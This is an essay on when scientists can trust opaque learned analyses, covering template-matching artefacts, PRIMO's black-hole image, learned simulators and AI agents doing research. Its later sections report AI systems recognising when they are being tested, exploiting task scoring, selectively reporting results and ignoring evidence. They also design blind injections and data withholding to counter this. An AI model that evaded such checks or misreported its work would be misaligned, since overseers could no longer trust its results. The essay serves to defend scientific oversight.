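Philosophers call a method opaque when people cannot follow why it gives the answers it does. Some argue that nobody can be sure such a method is right. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, and later Durán and Karin Jongsma, argued instead that scientists may believe a program's results if most of its results are trustworthy, even if nobody understands how the program works. This view is called computational reliabilism. Hacking made a similar point about biologists who use microscopes without knowing much optics.

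In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) support this view with a search for asteroids in old pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. An asteroid leaves a trail as it crosses the picture. Volunteers, 11,482 in all, found 1,488 trails, which astronomers used to train a program from Google. The program then found 2,487 more possible trails in the full archive, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68 per cent. They didn't need to know how the program recognised a trail, because they could look at each one themselves.

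A program's good record is evidence only about cases like those it was tested on. Suppose a program classifies 300 known cases without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049), so the error rate is probably lower. But this reasoning assumes that new cases come from the same source as the 300. The echo program, for example, could pass 300 tests in one kind of rock and fail every test in another.

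Doboszewski and Elder set conditions for trusting an opaque method. Its training examples should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and its users should keep track of the biases that their choices introduce. They should first test the method in areas that scientists have already explored by other means. Where this is impossible, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

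Scientists often have to judge a new instrument by whether its results agree with those of other methods, because it detects things nobody has seen before. But two programs trained on the same simulations can agree because they share a mistake, just as microscopists who shared a mistake agreed that mesosomes existed.

### Einstein from noise

Template matching can produce a false pattern from data that contain no pattern. The best-known example comes from cryo-electron microscopy, in which biologists freeze many copies of a molecule and photograph them with an electron microscope. The pictures are so noisy that the molecule is barely visible in each one, so biologists align many pictures and average them. They often align the pictures by matching each one to a template, an image of what they expect to see.

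*Einstein from Noise* (2024) analyses what happens when a program uses a portrait of Albert Einstein as the template for aligning pictures that contain only noise. The program shifts each picture to match the portrait as closely as possible, then averages them all. The average looks like Einstein, and the resemblance improves as the number of pictures grows.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the portrait has 10,000 pixels, half white and half black, and each pixel of a noise picture has a random brightness with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program scores a match by adding the noise brightness wherever the portrait is white and subtracting it wherever the portrait is black. In any one position, the score averages 0, with a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100. But the program tries about 10,000 positions and keeps the best. If the scores were independent, the best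 would typically be about 385. Spread over 10,000 pixels, that score means the noise is on average about 0.039 too bright where the portrait is white and 0.039 too dark where it is black.

Nobody could see such a small difference in one picture. Averaging M pictures divides the random variation by √M but leaves this difference as it was, because the program selected for it in every picture:

| Pictures averaged | Random variation per pixel | Trace of the portrait per pixel | Portrait compared with noise |
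|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.04 times |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.4 times |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 3.9 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 39 times |

In a real portrait, neighbouring positions give similar scores, which would weaken the trace somewhat but not remove it. Levine's false gravitational-wave signal arose in the same way.

A dispute of this kind began in 2013, when the journal *PNAS* published the structure of a molecule from HIV. The journal then published four more papers, and the main question was whether the pictures contained any information about the molecule or only noise.

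Collecting more data does not solve the problem. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) studies a simplified version in which a program rotates sets of points to match a template. It shows that averaging more observations can make the false structure more stable without removing the bias. The bias remains even when a weak signal is present. Under certain conditions, the signal changes the average only in proportion to the square of its strength, so halving a weak signal cuts its effect to about a quarter. A biologist imaging a very faint molecule might therefore get almost the same picture as if no molecule were there.

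Splitting the data in half and comparing the results doesn't help if both halves use the same picture of Einstein as a template, because both averages will look like Einstein.

### Running the noise test on other analyses

To run the same test on another analysis, an investigator replaces the data with noise and repeats every step, including any selection or adjustment that people made. She does this many times and counts how often the result is as striking as the one from the real data. If she leaves out a step, she will miss any pattern that the step creates.

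The noise should come from the instrument itself if possible, because invented noise may lack the peculiarities of the real thing. A microscopist could photograph ice with no molecules in it. LIGO's physicists could not shut out gravitational waves, so they shifted one detector's record in time relative to another's, by enough that no wave could appear in both at once. An investigator can also change the template. If the biologist matches the same pictures to a portrait of Marie Curie and gets her face, the face came from the template.

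In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested KOSMOS, an AI system that proposes hypotheses and analyses data by itself. They reconstructed its analyses of three problems in radiation biology and compared each claim with what random sets of genes would give. For example, if an AI system reports that twelve genes predict how patients respond to radiation, an investigator can run the same analysis on 1,000 random sets of twelve genes. If 200 of those sets predict the response equally well, the original result is little evidence that those twelve genes are specifically linked to the response, even if the prediction is accurate.

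### Finding particles that are not there

Biologists who use cryo-electron microscopy have to find the molecules in their large pictures before they can line them up. Programs do most of this work, called particle picking. *Structure from Noise* (2025) examines whether picking alone can create false structure. In one demonstration, a template-matching program searched pictures of pure noise, and the particles it picked produced structure that resembled the template.

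The reason is again selection. Suppose a program checks a million separate places in a picture of pure noise and keeps those that match the template by more than three standard deviations. Chance alone will produce about 1,350 false matches. They will average about 3.3 standard deviations, so with the 10,000-pixel portrait each would carry a trace of about 0.033 per pixel, nearly as much as alignment produces. This trace is there before anyone lines up the pictures, so a biologist who tests only the alignment will miss it.

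When a program learns to pick particles from labelled examples instead of using a single template, the examples can have a similar effect. If they all show one molecule from a few directions, the program will tend to pick patches that look like those views. To test for this, researchers can run the picker on pictures of empty ice, count the false picks, and average them. If the average looks like the molecule, the picker can create at least part of the structure that biologists want to measure.

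This check has to be separate from the one for preparation artefacts such as mesosomes, because those artefacts are in the specimen and even a picker that works perfectly will find them.

### PRIMO's picture of a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope's first image of the black hole in M87 showed a thick, blurred ring. In *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO*, Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2023) used the same 2017 data to produce a much thinner ring. Their program, PRIMO, fills the gaps in the data using patterns learned from simulated black holes, rather than general assumptions such as smoothness.

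Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2022) explain how PRIMO works in *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I*. They ran 30 simulations of hot gas moving around a black hole according to general relativity, and took 1,024 images from each, or 30,720 in all. They used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding a small set of patterns that can be added together to reproduce a large set of images. The first pattern resembles the average image. The second makes the ring thicker or thinner, and the next two make one side brighter. Twenty patterns account for 99 per cent of the variation among the images.

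PRIMO builds a picture by adding the patterns in different amounts:

I = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a₂₀u₂₀,

where each u is a pattern and each a is the amount of it. The program calculates what the telescopes would have recorded from this picture and adjusts the amounts, along with the picture's size and orientation, until the result fits the data.

Each pattern contains both coarse and fine detail, so the coarse detail the telescopes measured also determines fine detail they did not measure. Suppose that in the simulations a coarse feature of strength 1 always comes with a fine feature of strength 0.3. If the telescopes measure the coarse feature at strength 2, PRIMO adds the fine feature at strength 0.6. If the true ratio is 0.1, the picture will still fit the measurements, but the fine detail will be three times too strong.

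The new ring has a diameter of 41.5 ± 0.6 microarcseconds, within the range of 39 to 45 found by earlier methods. It is 9.6 ± 0.5 microarcseconds thick, about 23 per cent of its diameter. Earlier methods had shown only that the thickness was no more than about half the diameter.

### What PRIMO's picture can say about relativity

The size of the ring depends little on the simulations. For a thin ring, the strength of the signal falls to a minimum at a particular distance between telescopes, and astronomers can calculate the ring's diameter from that distance. For the M87 data, this calculation gives a diameter of about 42 microarcseconds without using PRIMO. The Event Horizon Telescope's separate teams had also found a ring without assuming one.

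The ring's width is less certain because it depends on measurements between widely separated telescopes, which were scarce in 2017. The width found by older methods depended mostly on how smooth the analysts required the picture to be, while PRIMO's depends partly on what relativity-based simulations predict. PRIMO's thin ring is therefore a reasonable estimate if relativity and the simulated gas are roughly right, but citing its thinness as evidence for relativity would be circular.

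Medeiros and colleagues checked how far the data determined the amount of each pattern in the image. Before fitting, they used the simulations to set a range of plausible amounts for each pattern. The data narrowed this range considerably for the most important patterns but much less for the later ones. Where the range hardly changes, the picture mostly reflects the training set. They also tried 12, 14 and 18 patterns instead of 20. The ring remained, but a faint extension below it did not appear in every version. Simulations often show such a feature, and it may be real, but the team concluded that the data can be explained without it.

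In 2022 tests on simulated data, PRIMO recovered two images from a simulation like those in its training set, and then a third of a black hole with a different spin. The black holes in the training images all had a spin of 0.9, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, while the third had a spin of 0.7. PRIMO could therefore handle an image outside its training set, though that image still came from a simulation based on relativity. In another test, described by Doboszewski and Elder, researchers trained PRIMO on random blotches instead of black holes. It could still reconstruct images of black holes, though it needed more patterns to do so. This is better evidence that PRIMO does not depend on relativity to recover an image's main features.

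PRIMO's good fit to the M87 data shows that images based on relativity are compatible with those data. To learn whether the data support relativity over a rival theory of gravity, astronomers could train a second version of PRIMO on images from the rival theory and compare the fits. If both versions fitted equally well, the data would not be evidence for one theory over the other.

Astronomers can also check the analysis using the size of the ring, which the data largely determine. The motions of stars near the centre of M87 give the black hole's mass, and relativity predicts how large a shadow a black hole of that mass should cast. The ring might not match this prediction, so the comparison is a test. But the motions of gas give a different mass, and Medeiros and colleagues left the exact relation between PRIMO's ring and the edge of the shadow for later work.

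PRIMO would be harder to trust for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. According to Doboszewski and Elder, none of the simulations the Event Horizon Telescope's scientists tried satisfied all eleven observational constraints on it. The scientists do not know whether the physics, the numerical methods or some of the measurements are at fault. If PRIMO learned from these simulations, it could copy any errors in them into the picture.

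### Learned simulators and false discoveries

Particle physicists face a similar risk when they use learned programs in place of their simulators. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) explains that physicists usually discover something new by finding a difference between their data and what existing theories predict. They get many of these predictions from simulations. Fully simulating one particle collision takes one to ten seconds, and a thorough analysis may need ten billion simulated collisions. At ten seconds each, these would take one processor about 3,000 years. The learned programs can be 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast.

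A learned generator can produce collisions that each look realistic but occur in the wrong proportions. Suppose ordinary collisions should produce 100 events of a rare kind, and a learned generator predicts 50. Physicists who observe 100 will see an excess of 50, when the typical variation is √50, or about 7. This signal of seven standard deviations is well above the usual standard for a discovery, but it comes entirely from the generator's error. To find the error, the physicists would have to compare the generator's proportions with those from the slow simulator or with real data in which they expect nothing new.

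A program that separates signal from background can mistakenly learn a fault in the detector. Grosso and colleagues mention gradual changes in calibration as one such fault. If most of the example signals come from a period when the detector read slightly high, the program may treat a high reading as a sign of a new particle.

They argue that physicists can no longer expect to prove in advance that such large models will behave properly, and so must verify the models after training. How strict the tests should be depends on what the model is for. A learned program that only selects candidates is like LIGO's templates, because physicists can count its false alarms separately. But if the program discards data as they arrive, nobody can recover what it discarded. A program that predicts the background needs much stricter checks, because its errors directly affect the estimate of significance.

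### AI agents that choose the analysis

An AI agent can run many analyses and decide which to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) identify four ways such systems can go wrong: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting information from the test data leak into the analysis, misusing the measures of success, and picking out favourable results after seeing them all. Weber's critics suspected him of doing the last of these with his thresholds. An investigator who sees only the final report cannot detect this selection, so she needs a log of every analysis the agent ran.

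A correct answer does not prove that the analysis was sound. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 attempts by AI agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two other models, the agents' results looked right but came from incorrect reasoning, which failed when the conditions changed.

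Agents also often disregard evidence. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports on a team that annotated each step agents took in 619 scientific reasoning tasks. In one experiment, an agent gathered its own evidence with an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of the tasks and made unsupported claims in 53 per cent. They successfully used contradictory evidence to revise their output only 26 per cent of the time, and an agent that keeps its first idea whatever the microscope shows would not have given up the mesosome.

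*ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) separates three questions that a final score combines: whether an agent chose a good experiment, whether it judged the value of each experiment correctly, and whether its conclusion was right. The method runs small pilot versions of the possible experiments, then labels each choice as supported, contradicted or unresolved. Guo tested it on 167,328 stored results from training machine-learning models. It certified 48.1 per cent of the decisions as close to the best available when the pilot runs were concentrated on the leading options, compared with 38.1 per cent when the same number of runs was spread evenly.

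So even the better method left more than half of the decisions uncertified. In a second test, it rejected only 121 of 960 negative controls, or 13 per cent. Guo found that the main limit was the correction for making many comparisons. Someone who makes 20 comparisons and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm must hold each one to 0.25 per cent, so many bad choices will go undetected. Further tests showed that an agent can rank its experiments well and still misdiagnose what is going on.

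Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had human experts judge whole projects. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent running Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

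The agents did all the engineering without help but tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. When they found no effect, they reported this as a substantial finding, although a null result from such a weak test means little. The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

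Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But some faults, such as exceeding a strict page limit, did not depend on the reviewers' taste. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, had almost all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, which may do better.

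### Four tests in order

An investigator should test a learned analysis on noise first, because this test requires no theory of the signal. The geologist can give the echo program recordings made while the sound source was off. If the program reports rock layers in them, she has to fix it before she can put much trust in its other results.

She can next test the program on known signals, using places where people have drilled down to the layer and measured its depth. Simulated echoes are easier to get, but if they come from the simulator that supplied the training examples, good results show only that the program learned what it was trained on. Someone other than the program's makers should choose the test cases and keep the answers hidden until the program has produced its results, as with LIGO's blind injections.

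The third test uses signals from outside the training set. The geologist can simulate rock in which sound travels at 3.3 kilometres a second instead of 3, then at 3.6 and 4. The program will report depths that are too small by 9, 17 and 25 per cent, so she will learn how quickly its errors grow. Doboszewski and Elder describe a cosmology program that failed this test. It learned to estimate the density of matter in the universe from a single simulated galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. But a program trained on one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another set, which used a different model. Nobody knows which set is closer to the real universe, so astronomers cannot rely on the 10 per cent figure for real galaxies.

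Last, the investigator needs a rival method with different assumptions, because all the simulations might share the same mistake. The geologist can put a second microphone some distance from the sound source. If the layer is flat and the rock above it uniform, an echo that takes t₀ seconds to return to the source reaches a microphone x kilometres away after

t = √(t₀² + x²/v²).

With t₀ = 2 seconds and x = 4 kilometres, the echo should arrive after 2.40 seconds if the speed is 3 kilometres a second, and after 2.24 seconds if it is 4. This method measures the speed in the rock instead of taking it from the simulator. If the second microphone records the echo at 2.24 seconds, the layer is 4 kilometres down and the learned program is wrong.

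## Planning the checks when the AI system's own theory is under test

The geologist could measure the speed of sound herself because nobody disputes what sound is. Checking a result would be harder if an AI system proposed a force that nobody had observed, designed a detector for it, wrote the simulator and the analysis, and reported a detection. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term "AI Scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, runs experiments to test them and revises its beliefs. Adam, an early example, was a laboratory robot that studied yeast genes. King expects later systems to be far more general and warns that they could automate error.

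### A hypothetical new force

In this invented case, an AI system claims that lead attracts other objects slightly more than gravity alone would explain, and that copper does not. It designs a torsion balance, a bar that hangs from a thin fibre and twists when something pulls on one end. The bar carries a 10-gram weight. A motor repeatedly brings a 1-kilogram lead ball to within 10 centimetres of the weight, measured between their centres, and takes it away again. By Newton's law, the ball's gravity pulls on the weight with a force of

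F = Gm₁m₂/d² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 1 × 0.01)/0.1² ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons.

The system predicts an extra pull one ten-thousandth as strong as gravity's, or about 6.7 femtonewtons (6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons). Its simulator calculates how far gravity alone should twist the bar. Its analysis program, trained on simulated runs, subtracts the calculated twist from the measured one and reports an excess of the predicted size.

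The subtraction depends on the distance to the ball. If the ball is 5 micrometres closer than the simulator assumes, its gravity is stronger by 2 × 0.000005/0.1, or one part in 10,000, which equals the entire predicted excess. If the system also adjusts the distance to best fit its theory, it will find the force in every run, whether or not the force exists. The student who tested Ohm's law on the voltmeter's own resistor would have had the same problem.

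The theory can also enter through the training examples. Grosso and colleagues warn that errors can grow when a flawed simulator produces training examples for a second program whose output is used in the analysis. They add that a program built to obey a law exactly cannot discover a violation of it. If the system's program assumes that the force fades with distance as the theory predicts, it cannot find that the force fades differently.

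People can find these places with the archaeologist's test for dependence, by working out which measurements they could keep if the force did not exist. They could keep a mass measured on an ordinary balance, but not the fitted distance.

### Repeated reports from one device and from several

The system could run its detector again and get the same result. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, work out how much such a repetition should count. With h, r and a as in their model for a single report (initial belief, the device's reliability, and an unreliable device's chance of a positive report), the probability of the hypothesis after n positive reports from one device is

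h(r + (1 − r)aⁿ) / (hr + (1 − r)aⁿ).

An unreliable device that gives a random report each time will probably give a negative one at some point, so three positive reports in a row are some evidence that the device is reliable. With h = 0.1 and both r and a at 0.5, they raise belief in the force to 0.50. Positive reports from three independent devices raise it to 0.75, because each report multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.25, or 3, which takes them from 9 to 1 against the force to 3 to 1 in favour.

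Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable scientific instruments usually have a bias that recurs with every use, and seldom behave like tossed coins. His example is OPERA, an experiment that appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Scientists suspected an unknown bias, so getting the same result again with the same equipment would hardly have persuaded them. Another experiment, ICARUS, used the same beam of neutrinos but a different detector, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's detector, though not one in the beam. The official explanation was a defect in OPERA's detector.

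The table gives the probability of the force after positive reports, for three kinds of unreliable device:

| Positive reports | Guesses afresh each time | Always repeats one answer, equally likely to be yes or no | Always gives a positive report (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Three from one device | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Three from independent devices | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

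If the device may have a fixed bias, repeating the measurement adds nothing. In the last column, a thousand positive reports from one device would still leave belief at 0.18.

More independence does not always help in these models. Bovens and Hartmann describe a case with h = 0.5 and both r and a at 0.2, in which two positive reports from one instrument raise belief to 0.80 and two from separate instruments raise it only to 0.77. An unreliable instrument of this kind rarely gives a positive report, so two in a row are good evidence that the instrument works. Claveau finds that fixed biases remove this exception when he compares complete independence with none. The exception returns for partly independent instruments, but only if the assumed chance that an instrument is reliable is below about 0.18. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that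 both models are limited by assuming that an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information. A clock that runs a little slow is unreliable but still useful, and someone who learns the error can correct for it.

The AI system's detector, simulator and analysis produce a single report, which is right only if all three work, so they do not count as three devices. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all work is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If three laboratories built copies from the system's drawings and ran its software, this would guard against a loose screw or a bad fibre, but an error in the simulator would affect all three laboratories.

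Even if detectors share only a simulator, that limits how much evidence further detectors can add. Suppose the prior probability that the force exists is 0.1, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the simulator contains an error that makes every detector using it report the force. However many of these detectors report the force, the probability that it exists cannot rise above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 0.27.

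The system used the same theory to predict the force and to design the detector, so the detector's reliability may depend on whether the force exists. Bovens and Hartmann also model this situation. Suppose the detector has an 80 per cent chance of being reliable if the hypothesis is true but only 20 per cent if it is false. With h = 0.1 and a = 0.5, a positive report raises belief in the hypothesis to 0.20. If the detector had the same overall chance of being reliable, but that chance did not depend on the hypothesis, the report would raise belief only to 0.16. The dependence helps because people are less inclined to blame the detector for an unlikely result when the detector is more likely to be reliable if that result is true.

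This is not a good reason to use the system's theory to justify trusting its detector. If someone starts out 90 per cent sure of the force, the connected detector raises their belief to 95 per cent and the unconnected one raises it to 98 per cent. If an unreliable detector always gives a positive report, the unconnected detector is better whatever people believed at first. That case is the most worrying one when the system has designed everything around the effect it expects.

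### What people should build or keep themselves

People should begin with the standards, weighing the balls and measuring the distance with equipment that the system did not design. They should enter the results as fixed numbers so that the system cannot adjust the distance to suit its theory. They should also write their own program to calculate the balls' gravity, which requires only Newton's law and the shapes of the parts.

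They can make the experiment less dependent on any simulator by building a second ball from copper. A solid copper ball and a hollow lead one can have the same mass and outer size, and by Newton's law a uniform hollow ball attracts outside objects as if its mass were at the centre. The two balls should therefore pull on the weight equally unless the new force exists. An error in the calculated distance affects both results and cancels when they subtract one from the other. The effect of an off-centre cavity would not cancel, so they should also turn the lead ball between runs.

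People also need a second detector of a different design. They might hang a weight from a sensitive balance and move much larger lead masses above and below it. To keep this detector independent, they should not use the system's simulator to choose its size or interpret its results.

### What the system may do

The AI system can still suggest experiments, design parts and write analysis programs, as long as people keep the real data from it while it is adjusting them. Grosso and colleagues recommend that AI agents use only simulated data while optimising an analysis, and that people save the observed data for the final test. A program tuned without the real data cannot be fitted to chance features of the noise in them. People should then run a frozen copy of the program on a computer that the system cannot access.

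When the system proposes experiments, people should ask for experiments where rival explanations predict different results. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, tested this approach on machine learning programs whose success had several possible causes. After one experiment, a method that chose by disagreement between the explanations identified the right cause in 88.7 per cent of cases, compared with 62.0 per cent for a method that chose the experiment with the highest expected score. Guo did not test physics experiments, but the reasoning applies to the lead ball. Running the same experiment for another year would probably give the same excess, but replacing the lead ball with a copper one could show whether the cause is the lead or an error in the distance.

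### Injections that the system cannot recognise

No one can produce the new force on demand, but gravity can imitate it. A weight of a tenth of a gram has one ten-thousandth of the ball's mass, so at the same distance its gravity matches the predicted extra pull. A technician can hide it in a sealed compartment that moves with the copper ball. According to the theory, copper does not exert the force, so the detector should show an excess when the weight is there and none when it isn't.

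Suppose the device can measure the pull to within 1 femtonewton in a week, and the technician tosses a coin each Monday for ten weeks to decide whether to put the weight in. A device whose reports don't depend on the weight has a 50 per cent chance of being right each week, however often it reports an excess. Its chance of passing all ten tests is 1 in 1,024. If the technician put the weight in every week, a device that always reported an excess would pass every test.

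These tests are worth much less if the system can tell them from real runs. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported evidence that models can recognise when people are testing them. In June 2026 METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reported evidence that models exploit how people score their tasks. A learned analysis can do something similar without any intention to deceive. If every injected run has a distinctive file name or a small disturbance on Monday morning, the program may learn to treat those runs differently.

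King says that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not try to mislead anyone. That is true of the lead ball, but the system could still report on the ball dishonestly, and its program could handle some runs differently from others.

The Bayesian model can include this possibility. Suppose people think the device has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, a 40 per cent chance of ignoring its input, and a 10 per cent chance of answering correctly in tests but reporting the force in every real run. Passing ten tests nearly rules out that the device ignores its input. The chance that it is reliable rises to about 83 per cent, and the chance that it recognises tests to about 17 per cent. A positive report from the lead ball then raises belief in the force from 0.1 to only 0.40, compared with about 0.99 if test recognition were not a possibility.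 More tests of the same kind would make almost no difference, because a device that recognises tests would pass those too.

People therefore have to make the runs look alike. The technician should open the compartment every Monday, including the weeks with the lead ball, and record the coin tosses on paper. The two balls should have the same paint and label. The system may still be able to tell them apart by temperature, because copper conducts heat much better than lead. People could withhold the temperature record from the system, but then its program couldn't correct for temperature changes. It is better to give a separate program all the data the system receives and see whether it can identify the injected runs. If it can, the system probably can too, though failure would not prove that the system can't.

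### Fixing what counts as failure, and what the checks cost

Before the first run, the system should state the size of the predicted pull, and people should decide what results would count against the theory. Suppose they plan to measure each ball for four weeks. The average for each ball has an uncertainty of 0.5 femtonewtons, so the difference between the two averages has an uncertainty of about 0.7. They could accept a difference between 4.6 and 8.8 femtonewtons as agreement with the theory, since that range is within three standard deviations of the predicted 6.7. A difference below 2.1 would count as a failure. Between 2.1 and 4.6, they could allow one more run, of a length they had chosen beforehand.

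A result above 8.8 should also count against the theory, even though something is pulling on the weight. The system may revise the theory to predict the larger pull, but it then needs new data to test the revision.

| Check | Main cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| People measure the masses and distances | Staff time and trusted standards | Causes they do not measure, such as magnetism |
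| Lead and copper balls | Half the running time | Other differences between the metals, such as how they conduct heat |
| Hidden weights | Ten more weeks of running | Any way in which the new force acts on the balance differently from gravity |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Freedom to improve the analysis after seeing the data | A real force of a different size |
| Second detector | Designing and building another instrument | Errors in physics that both designs rely on |

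If the gravity of the lead ball were known exactly, eight weeks with it would measure the extra pull to within about 0.35 femtonewtons. Dividing that time between the lead and copper balls doubles the uncertainty, and recovering the lost precision would take four times as long. Using both balls is still worthwhile, because a more precise measurement with lead alone would not remove the distance error.

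Checking the software may also take a lot of work. Grosso and colleagues say that as analyses become more complex, verifying one written by an AI agent can be as hard as writing it oneself. In this experiment, people could avoid some of that work by writing a much simpler program that only compares the average twist with lead to the average twist with copper. It might be less sensitive than the system's program, but people could read all of it.

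### Why a proof is easier to check than a measurement

A mathematician who receives a proof from an AI system may not have to trust the system. If the proof is written in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. The part of the program that does this checking can be small enough for people to examine closely. Grosso and colleagues credit this kind of checking with much of the recent progress in AI for mathematics, because agents can try risky ideas and still find out when they have failed.

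Once a mathematician accepts the formal statement and the axioms, she can use Lean to check the proof on her own computer. She still has to judge for herself whether the theorem is interesting and whether the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

Grosso and colleagues say nothing comparable exists for physics analyses. A program could prove that the system's software subtracts gravity correctly, assuming the ball is 10 centimetres away, but it could not prove from the data file that the ball was there, that no magnet was nearby or that the file came from the detector. People have to establish these facts by measuring, and each measurement needs its own checks.

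People planning the checks can still use formal proof for part of the work. If a proof shows that the system's theory implies a pull of 6.7 femtonewtons, they can test that prediction without following all the mathematics. A failed test would count against the theory or something in the experiment, but not against the derivation.

### Whether people must understand the theory first

One view is that people should not accept the system's result until they understand its theory, because otherwise they may not know where the detector will fail or which other causes to exclude. Grosso and colleagues hold that when a program finds an anomaly, physicists need an explanation of what makes it unusual before they can tell new physics from a fault in the detector. They think understanding matters less when a program only sorts events and people have thoroughly tested its error rate.

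A detector for a new force has no record of finding that force, and tests with injected weights show only that it can find gravity. This is a problem for the opposing view, that a good record is enough. It was enough for Regnault's thermometers because people could test them at many familiar temperatures. Grosso and colleagues argue more generally that people cannot fully validate a method on situations nobody has observed, which is where discoveries are likely to be.

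How much people need to understand depends on what they want to claim. To claim that a lead ball pulls on the weight more than a copper ball of equal mass, they need to understand the balance, the weights and the comparison, but not the system's theory. Physicists who reject that theory could do the same experiment. The second view is right about this claim, provided that people control the checks.

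The claim that the pull comes from the force the theory describes needs more support. People would have to know what the theory and its rivals predict at other distances and with other metals. They could get a list of predictions from the system without understanding how it derived them, but then they would have trouble judging whether it had left out the tests most likely to show the theory is wrong. Here the first view is more persuasive, although people could accept the theory gradually as its predictions succeeded, and come to understand it while they tested it.

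Some doubts would remain even if every check succeeded. People could not confirm that the hidden weight was a perfect substitute for the force, any more than Weber's critics could confirm this for their electrical pulses. The second detector would make a mistake less likely, but both detectors might respond to the same unknown effect. If two theories predict the same result in every experiment that people can do, those experiments cannot show which theory is right. People also could not prove that the system had failed to recognise their tests, only that they had looked for ways to tell the runs apart and found none.
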